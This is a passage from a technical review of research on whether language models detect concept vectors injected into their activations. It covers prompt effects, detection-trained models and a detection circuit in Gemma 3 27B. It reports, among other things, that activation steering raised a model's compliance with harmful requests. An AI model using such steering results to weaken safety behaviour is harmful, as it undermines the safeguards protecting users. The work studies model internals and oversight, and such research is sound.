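With the document, the injection moved the detection question about three times as far as the factual ones. Neither kind of bias explains this result. A constant push towards "yes" would have moved them equally. Shrinking all gaps in the same proportion as the factual ones would have moved the detection question by only about 0.7, less than the factual questions, because it started from a smaller gap. Without the document, the detection question moved no further than the factual ones, so Vogel's first hint of detection was weak evidence.

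Vogel concluded from the probabilities that the document's content mattered more than its length. Measured by the gap in the table, however, filler text made the answer at least as sensitive to the "cat" injection as the document did, though from a much lower starting point. With the false location, the gap moved less than half as far, even though the vector and almost all of the text were the same, so this result is harder to explain as noise.

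### Twenty-four prompts and nine concepts

In February 2026 Vogel, now publishing as Theia Pearson-Vogel, extended the study with three colleagues in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026). They used nine concepts and made each vector with ten random seeds. They combined four descriptions of the intervention with six background conditions: no document, the document on introspection, filler text, a poetic text about salience, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of introspection in psychology.

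With an accurate description of the injection and no document, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. With the document on introspection, it was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The document raised detection by almost 40 percentage points and false positives by only 0.6. With the document, the injection shifted the gap by about 4.4, compared with about 1.8 with filler text, based on the probabilities in the researchers' own summary, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*. Across nine concepts, the document therefore had an effect beyond that of added length, although this had not been clear for "cat".

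An accurate description of how injections work was neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to detect them with high accuracy. (Accuracy here is the average of the probabilities of a correct answer with and without an injection, so chance is 50%.) When the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, accuracy with the same document was 84%, against 70% with the accurate description. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" also reached 84%, with filler text as the only background. A model could answer that question from the presence of the concept alone, without comparing it with any baseline. With the accurate description and the poetic text, the injection lowered the probability of "yes" from 47% to 30%.

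Other models responded differently to the same prompts. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy with the accurate description and the document. In Llama 3.3 70B, adding the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because it then reported an injection in 97% of the cases without one.

#### How well the controls exclude a bias

The researchers asked four kinds of control question. With the accurate description of the injection, the model's answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious yes or no answer, by at most 8 points on questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions it often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The maximum shift on the detection question was 39.1 points. With some documents, answers shifted more on the questions the model often got wrong than on the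 detection question.

The first result is only weakly reassuring, because if a question starts with a 0.001% probability of "yes", a shift of 4.4 in the gap raises it only to 0.08%, well within the 0.2 points. Vogel's earlier figures are better evidence on this point because they are precise enough to convert into gaps. The questions about snakes and similar facts are a fairer comparison than the obvious ones, since the model is unsure enough for a small shift to be visible. They suggest that injections disturb uncertain answers in general. With the document on introspection, the answer to the detection question still shifted more than the answer to any control question.

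The choice of controls changed the interpretation of one of Vogel's experiments. In that experiment, a version of the model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning processed the first turn, and the original model then answered the question. Vogel had counted the resulting rise in "yes", from 0.8% to 6.0%, as detection. In the larger study, this swap moved answers to the detection question by 0.8 points on average and answers to questions with no clear answer by 11.9, so the researchers no longer interpreted the effect as detection.

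Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The length of the injection therefore cannot explain the effect. Concept vectors could still disturb the model more than random ones for reasons unrelated to detection, so the control questions matter too.

The researchers also asked the model which concept they had injected, and it had to answer with a number from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts. Answering with a number avoids the usual causal bypass in naming, because a vector that makes the word "bread" more likely does not make the right digit more likely. They measured mutual information, which is how much the answer narrows down the injected concept. Perfect answers would carry 3.17 bits. When read near the end of the model, the answers carried 0.61 bits with the accurate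 description alone and 1.05 bits with the document added. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, and with it the model nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

So the cache carried information about the concept, which neither a bias towards "yes" nor generic noise could supply. But a model can identify a concept without detecting the injection, and detection was at chance for the prompt with the most mutual information. Across the 24 prompts, mutual information correlated with the probability of "yes" after an injection (r = 0.68). This is weak evidence that detection and identification share a mechanism, because that probability doesn't account for false positives and the two larger models showed no significant correlation.

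### A signal that the last layers suppress

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to track the answer across the model's layers. Although the injection ended at layer 42, the probability of "yes" did not begin to rise until about layer 48. With the document on introspection, it approached 100% around layer 60 in runs with an injection, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept had been injected followed a similar pattern, peaking at layers 61 and 62.

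The intermediate probabilities need some caution. Later layers would normally still change these activations, so a "yes" probability near 100% at layer 60 isn't an answer the model was about to give. Vogel's first study also found a smaller rise in "yes" after layer 52 without injection. The rise between layers 46 and 52 appeared only with a strong injection and a document, and may be the more specific signal.

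The late suppression appeared in both larger models in the study, and Lederman and Mahowald also saw it in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught models to deny unusual abilities, that claims to have such abilities may be unlikely given the text models learned from, or that models may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They did not test these explanations. They also regard the gate features in Gemma 3 27B, which promote "No" by default, as a plausible counterpart to the suppression.

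### What this requires of a detector

The formula $H'-\mu(x)$ compares an activation with its baseline at a single position. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the position that produces the answer never receives the injected vector, so a detector has to work across positions.

The model could compare its activations with what the text accounts for at the positions where the concept is injected. An MLP layer at each of these positions would write an anomaly signal into the residual stream, later layers would store it in their keys and values, and attention heads would retrieve it once the question arrived. Alternatively, the concept itself could persist in the cache, and the model could make the comparison only after the question arrived. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that an anomaly signal that doesn't identify the concept, together with a persisting concept, could produce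 both the detection and the identification they observed. Their results are compatible with either design.

In both designs, some later component has to connect the detector's signal to the answer "yes" when the question is about injected thoughts. If the signal raised the logit for "yes" on every question, answers to factual questions would shift as much as answers to the detection question, as happened in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt can strengthen or weaken the connection. A model that never reports an injection may lack the signal or only the connection, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

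## Models trained to detect injections

A model that never reports injections may still carry a usable signal of them in its activations. To find out, researchers can train it on labeled runs with and without injections, then test it on concepts that were not in the training data. If a little training is enough for the model to detect those concepts, its activations must carry such a signal, and researchers can then examine what kind of detector has formed.

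Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained the open model DeepSeek-7B to detect injections. Each training example either injected one of 40 concepts at layer 20 of 32, only at the last token of the prompt, or injected nothing. The target reply named the concept if there was one and otherwise denied detecting anything. Before training, the model reported 3 of 240 injections and made false reports in 4 of 60 control trials. After training, it reported 95% of injections of 20 new concepts at every strength tested and made no false reports in 60 controls. It correctly named 85% of the new concepts at the lowest strength but only 55% at the highest, often because it got stuck repeating "I detect".

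The training method limits where the new detector can be. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to selected matrices. Here the corrections applied only to the attention matrices, so every MLP neuron kept its original weights and bias. The training therefore can't have built a neuron-per-direction detector in an MLP layer, although it may have changed the inputs that existing neurons receive from attention.

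Training also did not require a baseline that adapts to the text. It used five wordings of the question, and the control trials came from the same narrow setting, so a detector that had learned what activations normally look like after those five questions would have done just as well.

### Which vectors the trained models report

The 2026 version of the study, *Steering Awareness*, used seven models, 500 training concepts and 121 new test concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B did best, detecting 95.5% of injections and naming 71.2% of the concepts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa could not explain why Llama 3 8B, trained the same way, detected only 43%. None of the models reported an injection on clean inputs. In Gemma 2 9B, detection ranged from 87% to 95% across five groups of test concepts, which included verbs, words from 13 languages and formats such as Python code.

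The rejection of random noise mentioned earlier does not show that the trained models recognise meaningful content. Random vectors labelled "no injection" made up 12.5% of the training mix, so the models had learned to ignore them.

Training can also produce the opposite behaviour. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report interventions that used random directions. The model then reported an intervention in all 100 trials with new random directions and in none of 100 sham trials. It can't have done this with a single linear template, because any fixed template gives a positive reading for only about half of new random directions. Ferrara's intervention replaced the activations at the first three tokens instead of adding to them, so the model may have learned to detect that the normal activations were missing.

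Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models on vectors computed as differences between average activations, the same basic method as Lindsey's. In the most informative test in *Steering Awareness*, they built vectors for the test concepts with other methods, scaled them to the same length and injected them. Detection rates had a correlation above 0.9 with the vectors' cosine similarity to the kind used in training. Methods that gave similar directions, such as taking the weights of a linear classifier, led to detection rates of at least 67%. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis gave poorly aligned vectors, and the models detected almost none of them.

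This detector is directional, because a general anomaly detector should have reported at least some of the poorly aligned vectors. The PCA result alone would be weaker evidence. PCA here finds the direction along which activations vary most across 17 prompts about the same concept, and this direction may reflect the difference between a definition and a short story more than the concept itself. Even an ideal detector gives little weight to a direction that varies a lot without an injection. PCA also leaves the sign of the vector arbitrary, so some of the vectors may have pointed the wrong way.

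Gemma 2 9B also detected 87% to 91% of injections made between halfway and five-sixths of the way through the model, but only 12% of those made a quarter of the way through. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that concepts have not yet formed at the earlier layer. Since the model was trained only on injections at layer 28 of 42, it may also not have learned the directions that represent concepts in early layers.

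### How different concepts come to produce the same report

To follow an injection through Gemma 2 9B, Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran the same prompt with and without concept $c$ and took the difference between the activations at each later layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta_c^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)}_{\text{injected}} - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{clean}}.$$

At the injection layer, the difference between activations with and without the injection is just the injected vector. Its cosine similarity to a shared "detection direction", associated with reporting an injection, was about 0.2. As the difference passed through later layers, the similarity rose steadily to about 0.75 at the end of the model, and it varied little between 18 test concepts. The paper describes this as a rotation of different concepts towards one direction.

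The change also affects which words the model favours. The raw vector for "anger" slightly lowers the scores of "Yes" and "detect" when projected onto the vocabulary. By the last layer, the predicted difference strongly raises both and lowers "No" even more. The push towards a positive report therefore comes from the layers after the injection, not from the concept vector itself.

A single affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, predicted the final difference from the injected vector:

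$$\Delta_c^{(41)} \approx A v_c + b.$$

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fitted $A$ and $b$ on 140 training concepts. On new concepts, the predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the real differences, compared with 0.44 for a rescaled copy of the injected vector and 0.31 for the constant $b$ alone. When they injected the predicted vector in place of the real difference, the model reported an injection, which confirms that the predicted vector is sufficient for a report. But this vector already favours the words of a positive answer, so the result is weaker evidence of how the earlier layers produce such a vector.

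The map's success is less surprising than the comparison with 0.31 suggests. If the real differences have a similarity of 0.75 to the detection direction, then guessing that direction for every concept would already score about 0.75. Adding the right amount of the injected vector, which persists in the residual stream, improves the guess. From the reported similarities, the best mixture of the two would score about

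$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44^2+0.75^2-2(0.44)(0.75)(0.2)}{1-0.2^2}} \approx 0.81.$$

So most of the map's prediction is the original concept vector plus a vector that is the same for every concept. The single-layer design described earlier would leave exactly these two vectors in the residual stream, because its neurons all write the same anomaly vector. Adding a common vector to different concept vectors makes the sums point in more similar directions, so the later layers don't need to rotate anything.

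#### One template or many

A matched filter for an unknown concept needs a separate template for each candidate, and a neuron-per-direction detector needs a separate neuron. The affine map suggests something simpler. If $d$ is the detection direction, the predicted signal is

$$d\cdot(Av+b) = (A^\top d)\cdot v + d\cdot b,$$

which compares every injected vector with the same template, $A^\top d$. This could work if concept vectors have a component in common. They may well have one, since the recipe subtracts the same average over everyday words such as "hammer" and "door" from each of them. Their initial similarity of 0.2 to the detection direction points the same way, as random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A shared template would also explain why detection tracks similarity to the training vectors.

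But a bank of many neurons could produce the same geometry. With no injection, the difference $\Delta$ is zero by definition, but the map still predicts $b$, so the map can't hold down to zero strength. The response may have thresholds, as a bank of neurons would, with $b$ being the common vector the neurons write once they fire. Alternatively, $b$ may come from the component that the concept vectors share. Removing that component from the vectors before injecting them would help distinguish these explanations.

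Training is unlikely to have produced a new neuron for every concept. The 2026 study trained the MLP layers, but its corrections let each weight matrix read its input along at most 32 new directions. This kind of MLP layer has two matrices that read its input, so each layer could gain at most 64 new directions, far fewer than the 500 training concepts. Existing neurons could have covered more of the concepts.

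Detection also required attention. Fonseca Rivera and Africa froze the attention outputs in layers after the injection at their values from a run without it, while the MLP layers could still respond to the injected vector. For "anger", the detection score fell from 0.72 to 0.54 when they froze attention in two layers and to 0.39 when they froze it in all thirteen, close to the score of 0.35 without an injection. So the detector can't consist of MLP neurons alone. No small group of heads was responsible, since ablating the five most important heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%.

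None of this shows how the model obtains its baseline. The researchers calculated $\Delta$ by subtracting a clean run of the same prompt, but the model has only the altered run. It may have learned to estimate what is normal for each prompt, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest, or it may use a fixed template that happens to give low readings on the prompts they tested. They checked whether text about one concept interfered with detecting another, and found detection rates of 70% at strength 2 and 84% at strength 16. A better test of the baseline would use text that strongly activates a concept from the training set, without injecting anything.

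The trained models could detect injections but did not use this ability to resist them. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with harmful requests, compliance rose from 1% to 19% in the original model and from 23% to 55% in the detection-trained one. The training itself had also weakened the model's safety behaviour, since compliance was 23% even before steering.

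### Training models to locate an injection

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained models on a different task because they distrusted yes-or-no answers. As described earlier, detection and factual answers are almost perfectly correlated in Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude from this that the yes-or-no test only measures a bias towards "yes" in small models, although they show this for only one. In an appendix, they instead treat the same correlation as evidence of genuine detection, but the main text's interpretation is better.

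Their alternatives are the two tasks from their earlier work: locating an injection and comparing the strengths of two injections. Without training, Llama 3.2 1B did no better than chance at locating injections among five sentences, while the 3B model reached about 65% accuracy at its best layer and injection strength.

To train the models, Hahami and colleagues gave them ten sentences, injected a vector into one and rewarded them for giving that sentence's number. Injecting concept vectors at randomly chosen layers produced the best results. The table gives accuracy averaged over layers and injection strengths, and chance is 10%.

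| Model | Number of layers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The smallest model seems to have gained the most, but the comparison favours it. Training used injections only in the first 16 layers, which make up all of the 1B model but only half of the 8B one, while the tests covered the full depth of each model. The earlier experiments on Llama 3.1 8B also showed that late injections leave larger models few layers in which to pass on the injection's location.

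Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transfers to comparing injection strengths, a task the models were not trained on. In the version of the 1B model that also learned to name the concept, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance is 50%, so the average is weak evidence of transfer. But at the best combination of layer and strengths, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the model learned something that transfers in some settings.

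Training on random vectors helped much less, raising the 1B model's accuracy at locating injected concepts to only 14.9%. This fits the results for the directional detectors in *Steering Awareness*, which also worked best on vectors similar to their training vectors. But the 3B model's scores were identical before and after training on random vectors, to the last reported digit, so that training may have failed. Ferrara's model easily learned to report random directions.

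Introspection Fine-Tuning does not train a model to decide whether anything was injected, because every training example contains an injection and the reply already begins with a statement that the model detects one. As in the earlier localisation tasks, the model can use the other sentences as the baseline.

The location of an injection may also be easy to read from the model's activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict which of nine sentences contained an injection, using the activation at the position where the model would answer. They tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Before the model had any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe reached 98.3%,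 while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of base training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

These figures are for strong injections at the first layer, using vectors four times as long as a typical activation. Even so, a transformer with random weights evidently carries a trace of the injection's location to later positions, and fine-tuning may only need to teach the model to map that trace to the sentence number. A high score on this task is therefore poor evidence that a model has an anomaly detector like the one Lindsey proposed.

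### What carries over to untrained models

Trained detectors show that the later layers of a transformer can turn many different injections into one report after small changes to the weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that an even smaller change, a single trained bias vector, also improves detection. It is less clear how much of the detection mechanism existed before training.

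Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that training redirected an existing pathway. An affine map predicted the effect of an injection almost as well in the original Gemma 2 9B (similarity 0.79) as in the trained model (0.83). But the original model's map predicted a vector in a different direction, and injecting that vector did not make the trained model report anything. Injected vectors persist in any transformer's residual stream, so their later effects are partly predictable whether or not the model uses them. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the original model already had a detector that training only had to connect.

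Ferrara found that models not trained to detect injections didn't reliably report interventions that could be detected from their activations. In 11,216 pairs of trials with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, the models' answers distinguished interventions from shams no better than guessing. Linear probes at the layer of the intervention distinguished them with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, and probes a few layers later made no errors on 48 test examples. Qwen always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but it stated lower confidence in that answer after an intervention. The probes' success doesn't mean that the models themselves compare their activations with a baseline.

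Detectors that arise without this training also seem to respond to different things. Opus 4.1 noticed negated concept vectors about as often as the originals, whereas a detector with one shared template would count a negated vector as evidence against an injection. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that most of the eight open models they tested could report random noise without being trained to. They added fresh noise to the output of every attention and MLP layer while the model read a sentence. At the strongest noise level that left simple comprehension intact, most models reported a disturbance at least 95.9% of the time, and none did so more than 12.6% of the time when there was no disturbance. This noise differs from a single random vector added at one layer, so the results don't contradict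 those of Fonseca Rivera and Africa. But they are a reason not to assume that untrained models are as insensitive to noise as the trained detectors.

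## March 2026: the detection circuit found in Gemma 3 27B

Lindsey's proposal concerns models that report injections without being trained to. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, on which Lindsey was an adviser, was the first study to look for the proposed detector inside such a model. The researchers used Gemma 3 27B, which did best at the task among the open models of similar size they tried.

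### Five hundred concepts and seven prompts

Macar and colleagues added 450 words from 20 categories to Lindsey's 50. They used his prompt, varied the trial number in it from 1 to 10, and ran 100 trials per concept. Injecting at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4 gave the highest rate of correct reports, so they used that setting for most of the work. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each reply coherently claimed to notice an injected thought. On average, Gemma reported 38.2% of injections and none in the control trials.

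Detection rates varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It nearly always detected garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, but missed irony, karma, pillows and silk every time. Opus 4.1 had done best on abstract nouns, so the concepts that are easy to detect seem to differ between models. Some missed concepts still influenced the reply. With "irony" injected, Gemma denied detecting anything, but described its situation as a frustrating example of "being asked to understand if something is happening to understanding itself".

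A language model grading replies may misjudge some of them systematically. The overall detection rate does not seem to depend on such errors, because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues later had Gemma fill in a yes-or-no field that a simple program read, and found a similar rate of 44.7% at the same layer.

The seven versions of the prompt included Lindsey's original, his alternative ending that invites the model to talk about any concept it likes, and a sceptical version that gives the injection rate as 20% and asks for caution. None of these three led to false positives, and both Gemma and the much larger Qwen3-235B still detected a moderate share of injections. A fourth version promised a reward for detecting an injection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. The models still detected injections, again without false positives. This is better evidence against Shiller's playwright objection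 than Lindsey's own control, since a model that says "yes" only so that it can mention the word "ocean" gains nothing when mentioning it carries a penalty.

The other three versions worked less well. A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in Qwen. When the prompt gave only vague hints about injections or did not mention them, both models made more false reports and detected fewer injections. The researchers also changed the dialogue format. Gemma still detected some injections, with no false positives, when they swapped or removed the user and assistant roles, but it reported injections that had not happened when they turned the exchange into a story about an AI.

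These results make it unlikely that detection depends on one exact wording. But they barely address the earlier objection that a fixed baseline might happen to suit the prompt, because the topic stays the same. There is also evidence against an accurate prompt-dependent baseline. Gemma gives no false positives for trial numbers 1 to 10, but it reliably reports a thought about apples when the prompt contains "Trial 30". If the model predicted its normal activation well for every prompt, changing the number would change the activation and the prediction together, so there would be no anomaly to detect. However, the number may cause the false report by a route that bypasses the detector.

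Wording can also affect whether a detected signal leads to a report. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues normally asked Gemma what it saw in an image before asking about an injected thought. When they reversed the order, detection fell from 44.7% to zero. They then added a second vector at layer 45, pointing from activations that lead to "no" towards activations that lead to "yes". Detection rose to 80%, and in 38.7% of trials Gemma also named the right concept and described it as a thought rather than something it saw. The same vector caused one false report on 12 neutral images. The injected concept was therefore still available under the reversed order, even though Gemma hadn't reported it, so a low detection rate under some prompt is poor evidence that the detector failed to respond.

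### More than one direction

Perhaps the concepts that Gemma detects simply share a component that makes it answer "yes". To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 "success" concepts, with a detection rate of at least 32%, and 258 "failure" concepts. They chose the cutoff that made the two groups easiest to separate in activation space. The difference between the average success vector and the average failure vector, scaled to length one, gives a direction $d$. Any concept vector then splits into two parts,

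$$v = (v\cdot d)\,d + r,$$

where the first part is the projection onto $d$ and the residual $r$ is everything else. The researchers exchanged one part at a time with that of a random concept from the other group.

| Concepts | Own vector | Projection exchanged | Residual exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Failure | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Exchanging either the projection onto $d$ or the residual closed between 38% and 47% of the gap between the two groups' detection rates, so both parts of the vector matter about equally. If detection depended only on $d$, exchanging the projection would have closed the whole gap, and exchanging the residual would have changed nothing.

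Despite this result, the model might use a single direction that differs somewhat from $d$, in which case the residual would contain part of it. Macar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the direction that best predicts detection rates in a linear regression. For success concepts, exchanging the residual now lowered detection from 65.3% to 31.6%, while exchanging the projection lowered it to 49.6%. But a regression on 500 concepts in 5,376 dimensions may not find the right direction either.

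A further test needs no guess about the direction. Take two concept vectors $A$ and $B$, and inject first $A-B$ and then $B-A$. A detector with a single template $w$ gets the readings

$$w\cdot(A-B) \quad\text{and}\quad w\cdot(B-A) = -\,w\cdot(A-B).$$

At most one of these can exceed a positive threshold, so at most one of the two injections should lead to a report. But both injections led to reports in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of success concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of failure concepts. This rules out a single template, whatever its direction, as the whole explanation. Gemma therefore differs from the models trained by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, whose results a shared template could explain. The result also fits Lindsey's finding that Opus 4.1 noticed negated vectors about as often as the originals.

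Macar and colleagues removed the component along $d$ from the success vectors and extracted the three directions along which the remainders varied most. These roughly contrast casual with formal language, concrete things with abstract ones, and emotions with careers. Gemma reported injections both ways along all three, such as towards the abstract and towards the concrete, as one would expect if it responds to a departure from some normal value and not to a particular kind of content.

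The researchers also tried to predict each concept's detection rate. The projection onto $d$ explained 30.9% of the variance between concepts, a linear regression on the whole vector explained 44.4%, and a regression on 4,500 transcoder features from layers after the injection explained 62.4%. They take the last figure as a sign of nonlinear computation on top of the injected vector. It is weaker evidence than the opposite pairs, because some of these features are close to the output, and activity there should predict the answer better than the injected vector does under almost any mechanism.

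The reason the direction $d$ matters is less clear. Under the logit lens, one end corresponds to words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other to words such as "confused" and "ambiguous". Ordinary prompts about coding, science and concrete objects project positively onto $d$, while abstract concepts and questions about the model's identity project negatively. A push towards the factual end may therefore be especially out of place just after a question about the model's own thoughts. If so, $d$ would be part of a genuine anomaly signal.

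But steering Gemma along $d$ on unrelated prompts also makes its replies more assertive and less cautious, and a more assertive model may be more willing to say "yes". Macar and colleagues found that a version of $d$ computed at layer 45 also makes replies sound surprised, while the layer 37 version does not. They suggest that the later layers add a signal of novelty. Another possibility is that the layer 45 version partly encodes the report Gemma is about to make, since many of its successful reports begin with exclamations such as "oh wow".

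### From the injection to layer 45

To find the layers responsible for detection, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. The injected vector stayed in the residual stream, so this removed only the layer's response to it. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP, eight layers after the injection, had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. In the reverse test, they copied each component's output from a run with an injection into a run without one. Only the layer 45 MLP's output raised detection significantly. This MLP also had the largest effect when they injected the concepts at layer 29, so its role does not depend on its distance from the injection.

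The model still made about three-fifths of its reports without layer 45's response, so other layers must carry enough of the signal to produce a report.

Replacing the output of a whole attention layer in the same way hardly changed detection. The researchers also tested the 50 heads with the largest estimated influence on the answer. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, before and after adding each head's output, to separate detected from undetected concepts. Adding the output lowered the probes' accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points. This shows that no single head adds much information about which concepts Gemma will detect. However, a head that relayed every injection equally well, or that supplied the baseline, would not raise the probes' accuracy either.

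As the injection strength increases, attention heads in the following layers attend more to the positions with the injected vector and less to the marker at the start of the text. But this shift is about the same for the concepts that Gemma detects most often and those it detects least often. Many heads may also share a role, as they seem to in the trained version of Gemma 2 9B, in which case removing one layer at a time would miss it. Macar and colleagues describe the role of attention as unclear.

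In these experiments, the injected vector is present at the position where Gemma writes its answer, so MLP layers can respond to it without relying on attention. This circuit cannot on its own explain the results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, whose model had to retrieve the injected concept from earlier positions.

### Gate features and evidence carriers

Macar and colleagues examined the MLP layers using the transcoders from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which cover every layer of Gemma 3. Each transcoder in the study has about 262,000 features, twelve times as many as the layer has neurons. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the normalised input. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the feature outputs its output vector multiplied by that sum; otherwise it outputs zero.

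The researchers began at the answer and worked backwards. They scored each feature $f$ by how far it pushes the model towards "Yes" or "No",

$$\text{score}_f = a_f\;\, o_f\cdot(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}}),$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $o_f$ its output vector, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the vectors that the final layer uses to compute the two logits. The 200 features with the most negative scores became the candidate gate features. Many of them are most active when nothing is injected. Their activity falls as the strength increases, and it falls for the negated vector too, so a plot of activity against strength looks like an upside-down V.

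The top-ranked gate feature, in layer 45, correlates at −0.851 with the size of the injection. In ordinary text, it is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". Another gate feature, in layer 50, responds before phrases such as "look no further". Both features are for the word "no" in general and have no special connection to injected thoughts.

If an injection lowers a gate feature's activity, something between the injection and the gate has to respond to the injected vector. The researchers looked for features that become more active as the injection strength increases, correlate somewhat with both detection and identification, and have an output vector that points against the direction the gate feature reads. They found hundreds of thousands of these features, which they call evidence carriers. Evidence carriers are most common in layer 38, right after the injection,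 while the gate features are in layers 45 to 61.

Some evidence carriers are specific to a concept. One responds to geological terms and activates when the researchers inject "granite", and another responds to astronomy and activates for "constellations". Others, such as features for interjections and informal transitions, appear for many concepts.

To test whether these features cause the reports, Macar and colleagues changed the features' activity at the last position of the prompt, just before the reply. In runs with an injection, they set the features to the levels they have without one, and in runs without an injection, they set them to the levels they have with one.

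| Features changed | Injection present, features returned to normal | No injection, features set to injected levels |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gate features | detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | detection rises to at most 25.1% |
| Up to 441,000 evidence carriers | detection falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | detection rises to about 10.5% |

The paper calls the first intervention ablation, which is slightly misleading for the gate features, because returning them to normal means turning them back up. Turning up 200 features that favour "No" unsurprisingly leads to fewer reports of an injection, so the reverse test is more informative. When nothing was injected, lowering the gate features' activity to the levels seen with an injection made Gemma report an injection in up to a quarter of trials.

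The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had almost no effect in either test, even though some of them become more active when a concept is injected. Gemma seems to report an injection mainly because the push towards "No" weakens.

The evidence carriers suppress the gates. At strength 4, the top gate feature's activity was roughly 1,700 to 2,300 for six example concepts. Returning all the evidence carriers to normal raised it to between 3,800 and 5,950, and returning only the top 5% also raised it substantially. Doing the same to features with little estimated influence on the gate barely changed its activity. The carriers worked in the same way for "trees", which Gemma detected 97% of the time, and "monuments", which it never detected, but they do not suppress the gate enough for concepts like "monuments". This difference is modest. The gate's activity has a correlation of −0.228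 with the detection rate, so it accounts for about 5% of the variance in that rate. The top gate therefore explains how Gemma responds to stronger injections much better than why it misses some concepts.

In the reverse tests, setting the evidence carriers to their injected levels raised detection to only 10.5%, compared with 25.1% from setting the gate features directly. The two results should be about the same if the evidence carriers affect the answer only by suppressing gates and account for all of that suppression. The injected vector may suppress some gates directly, since it is still in the residual stream when the later layers read it. The transcoders may also miss part of what the MLP layers compute, and small errors can add up over 24 layers. So the two groups of features are probably not the whole circuit.

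A separate calculation supports the main route. Let $L$ be the quantity to explain, such as the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, and let $s$ be the injection strength. Within one layer, the effect of the strength splits into contributions from the features,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_f \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_f}\,\frac{\partial a_f}{\partial s} + \text{error}.$$

Each term multiplies how strongly a feature responds to the injection by how strongly the answer responds to the feature. A feature that responds to the injection but does not influence the answer gets a score near zero. The researchers added up these terms over increasing injection strengths, starting from zero, because both factors change with strength. For "bread", the contributions ran from features at layer 37, some related to food, through evidence carriers in the middle layers to the top gate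 feature. Attention at layers 39 and 61 also stood out in this calculation, although removing any one attention layer had made little difference.

Because the gate features promote "no" in general, an injection might weaken "no" as an answer to any question. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts while asking Gemma 100 unrelated factual questions whose correct answer was no, and it never switched to "yes". Like Lindsey's control, this test compares answers, not logits, so it could miss a bias toward "yes" too small to change the answer. Measuring the gate features' activity on the control questions would show whether injection suppresses them there too.

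### How a peak at zero can arise

The upside-down V is the most distinctive part of the circuit, and a small example shows why it takes more than one ReLU neuron. Let $\alpha$ be the injection strength, with negative values for the negated vector. Leaving normalisation aside, the input to a neuron changes linearly with $\alpha$, so its activation is

$$\max(0,\; k\alpha + c)$$

for some constants $k$ and $c$. If $k$ is positive, this never falls as $\alpha$ increases. If $k$ is negative, it never rises. No choice of constants makes it rise up to $\alpha=0$ and fall afterwards.

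Two neurons in one layer can do it together. Let one of them compute $p=\max(0,\alpha)$ and the other $n=\max(0,-\alpha)$. Each responds to only one sign of the injection, like an evidence carrier. Now give both the output vector $-g$, where $g$ is a direction of length one that a later gate neuron reads. The layer adds

$$-(p+n)\,g = -|\alpha|\,g$$

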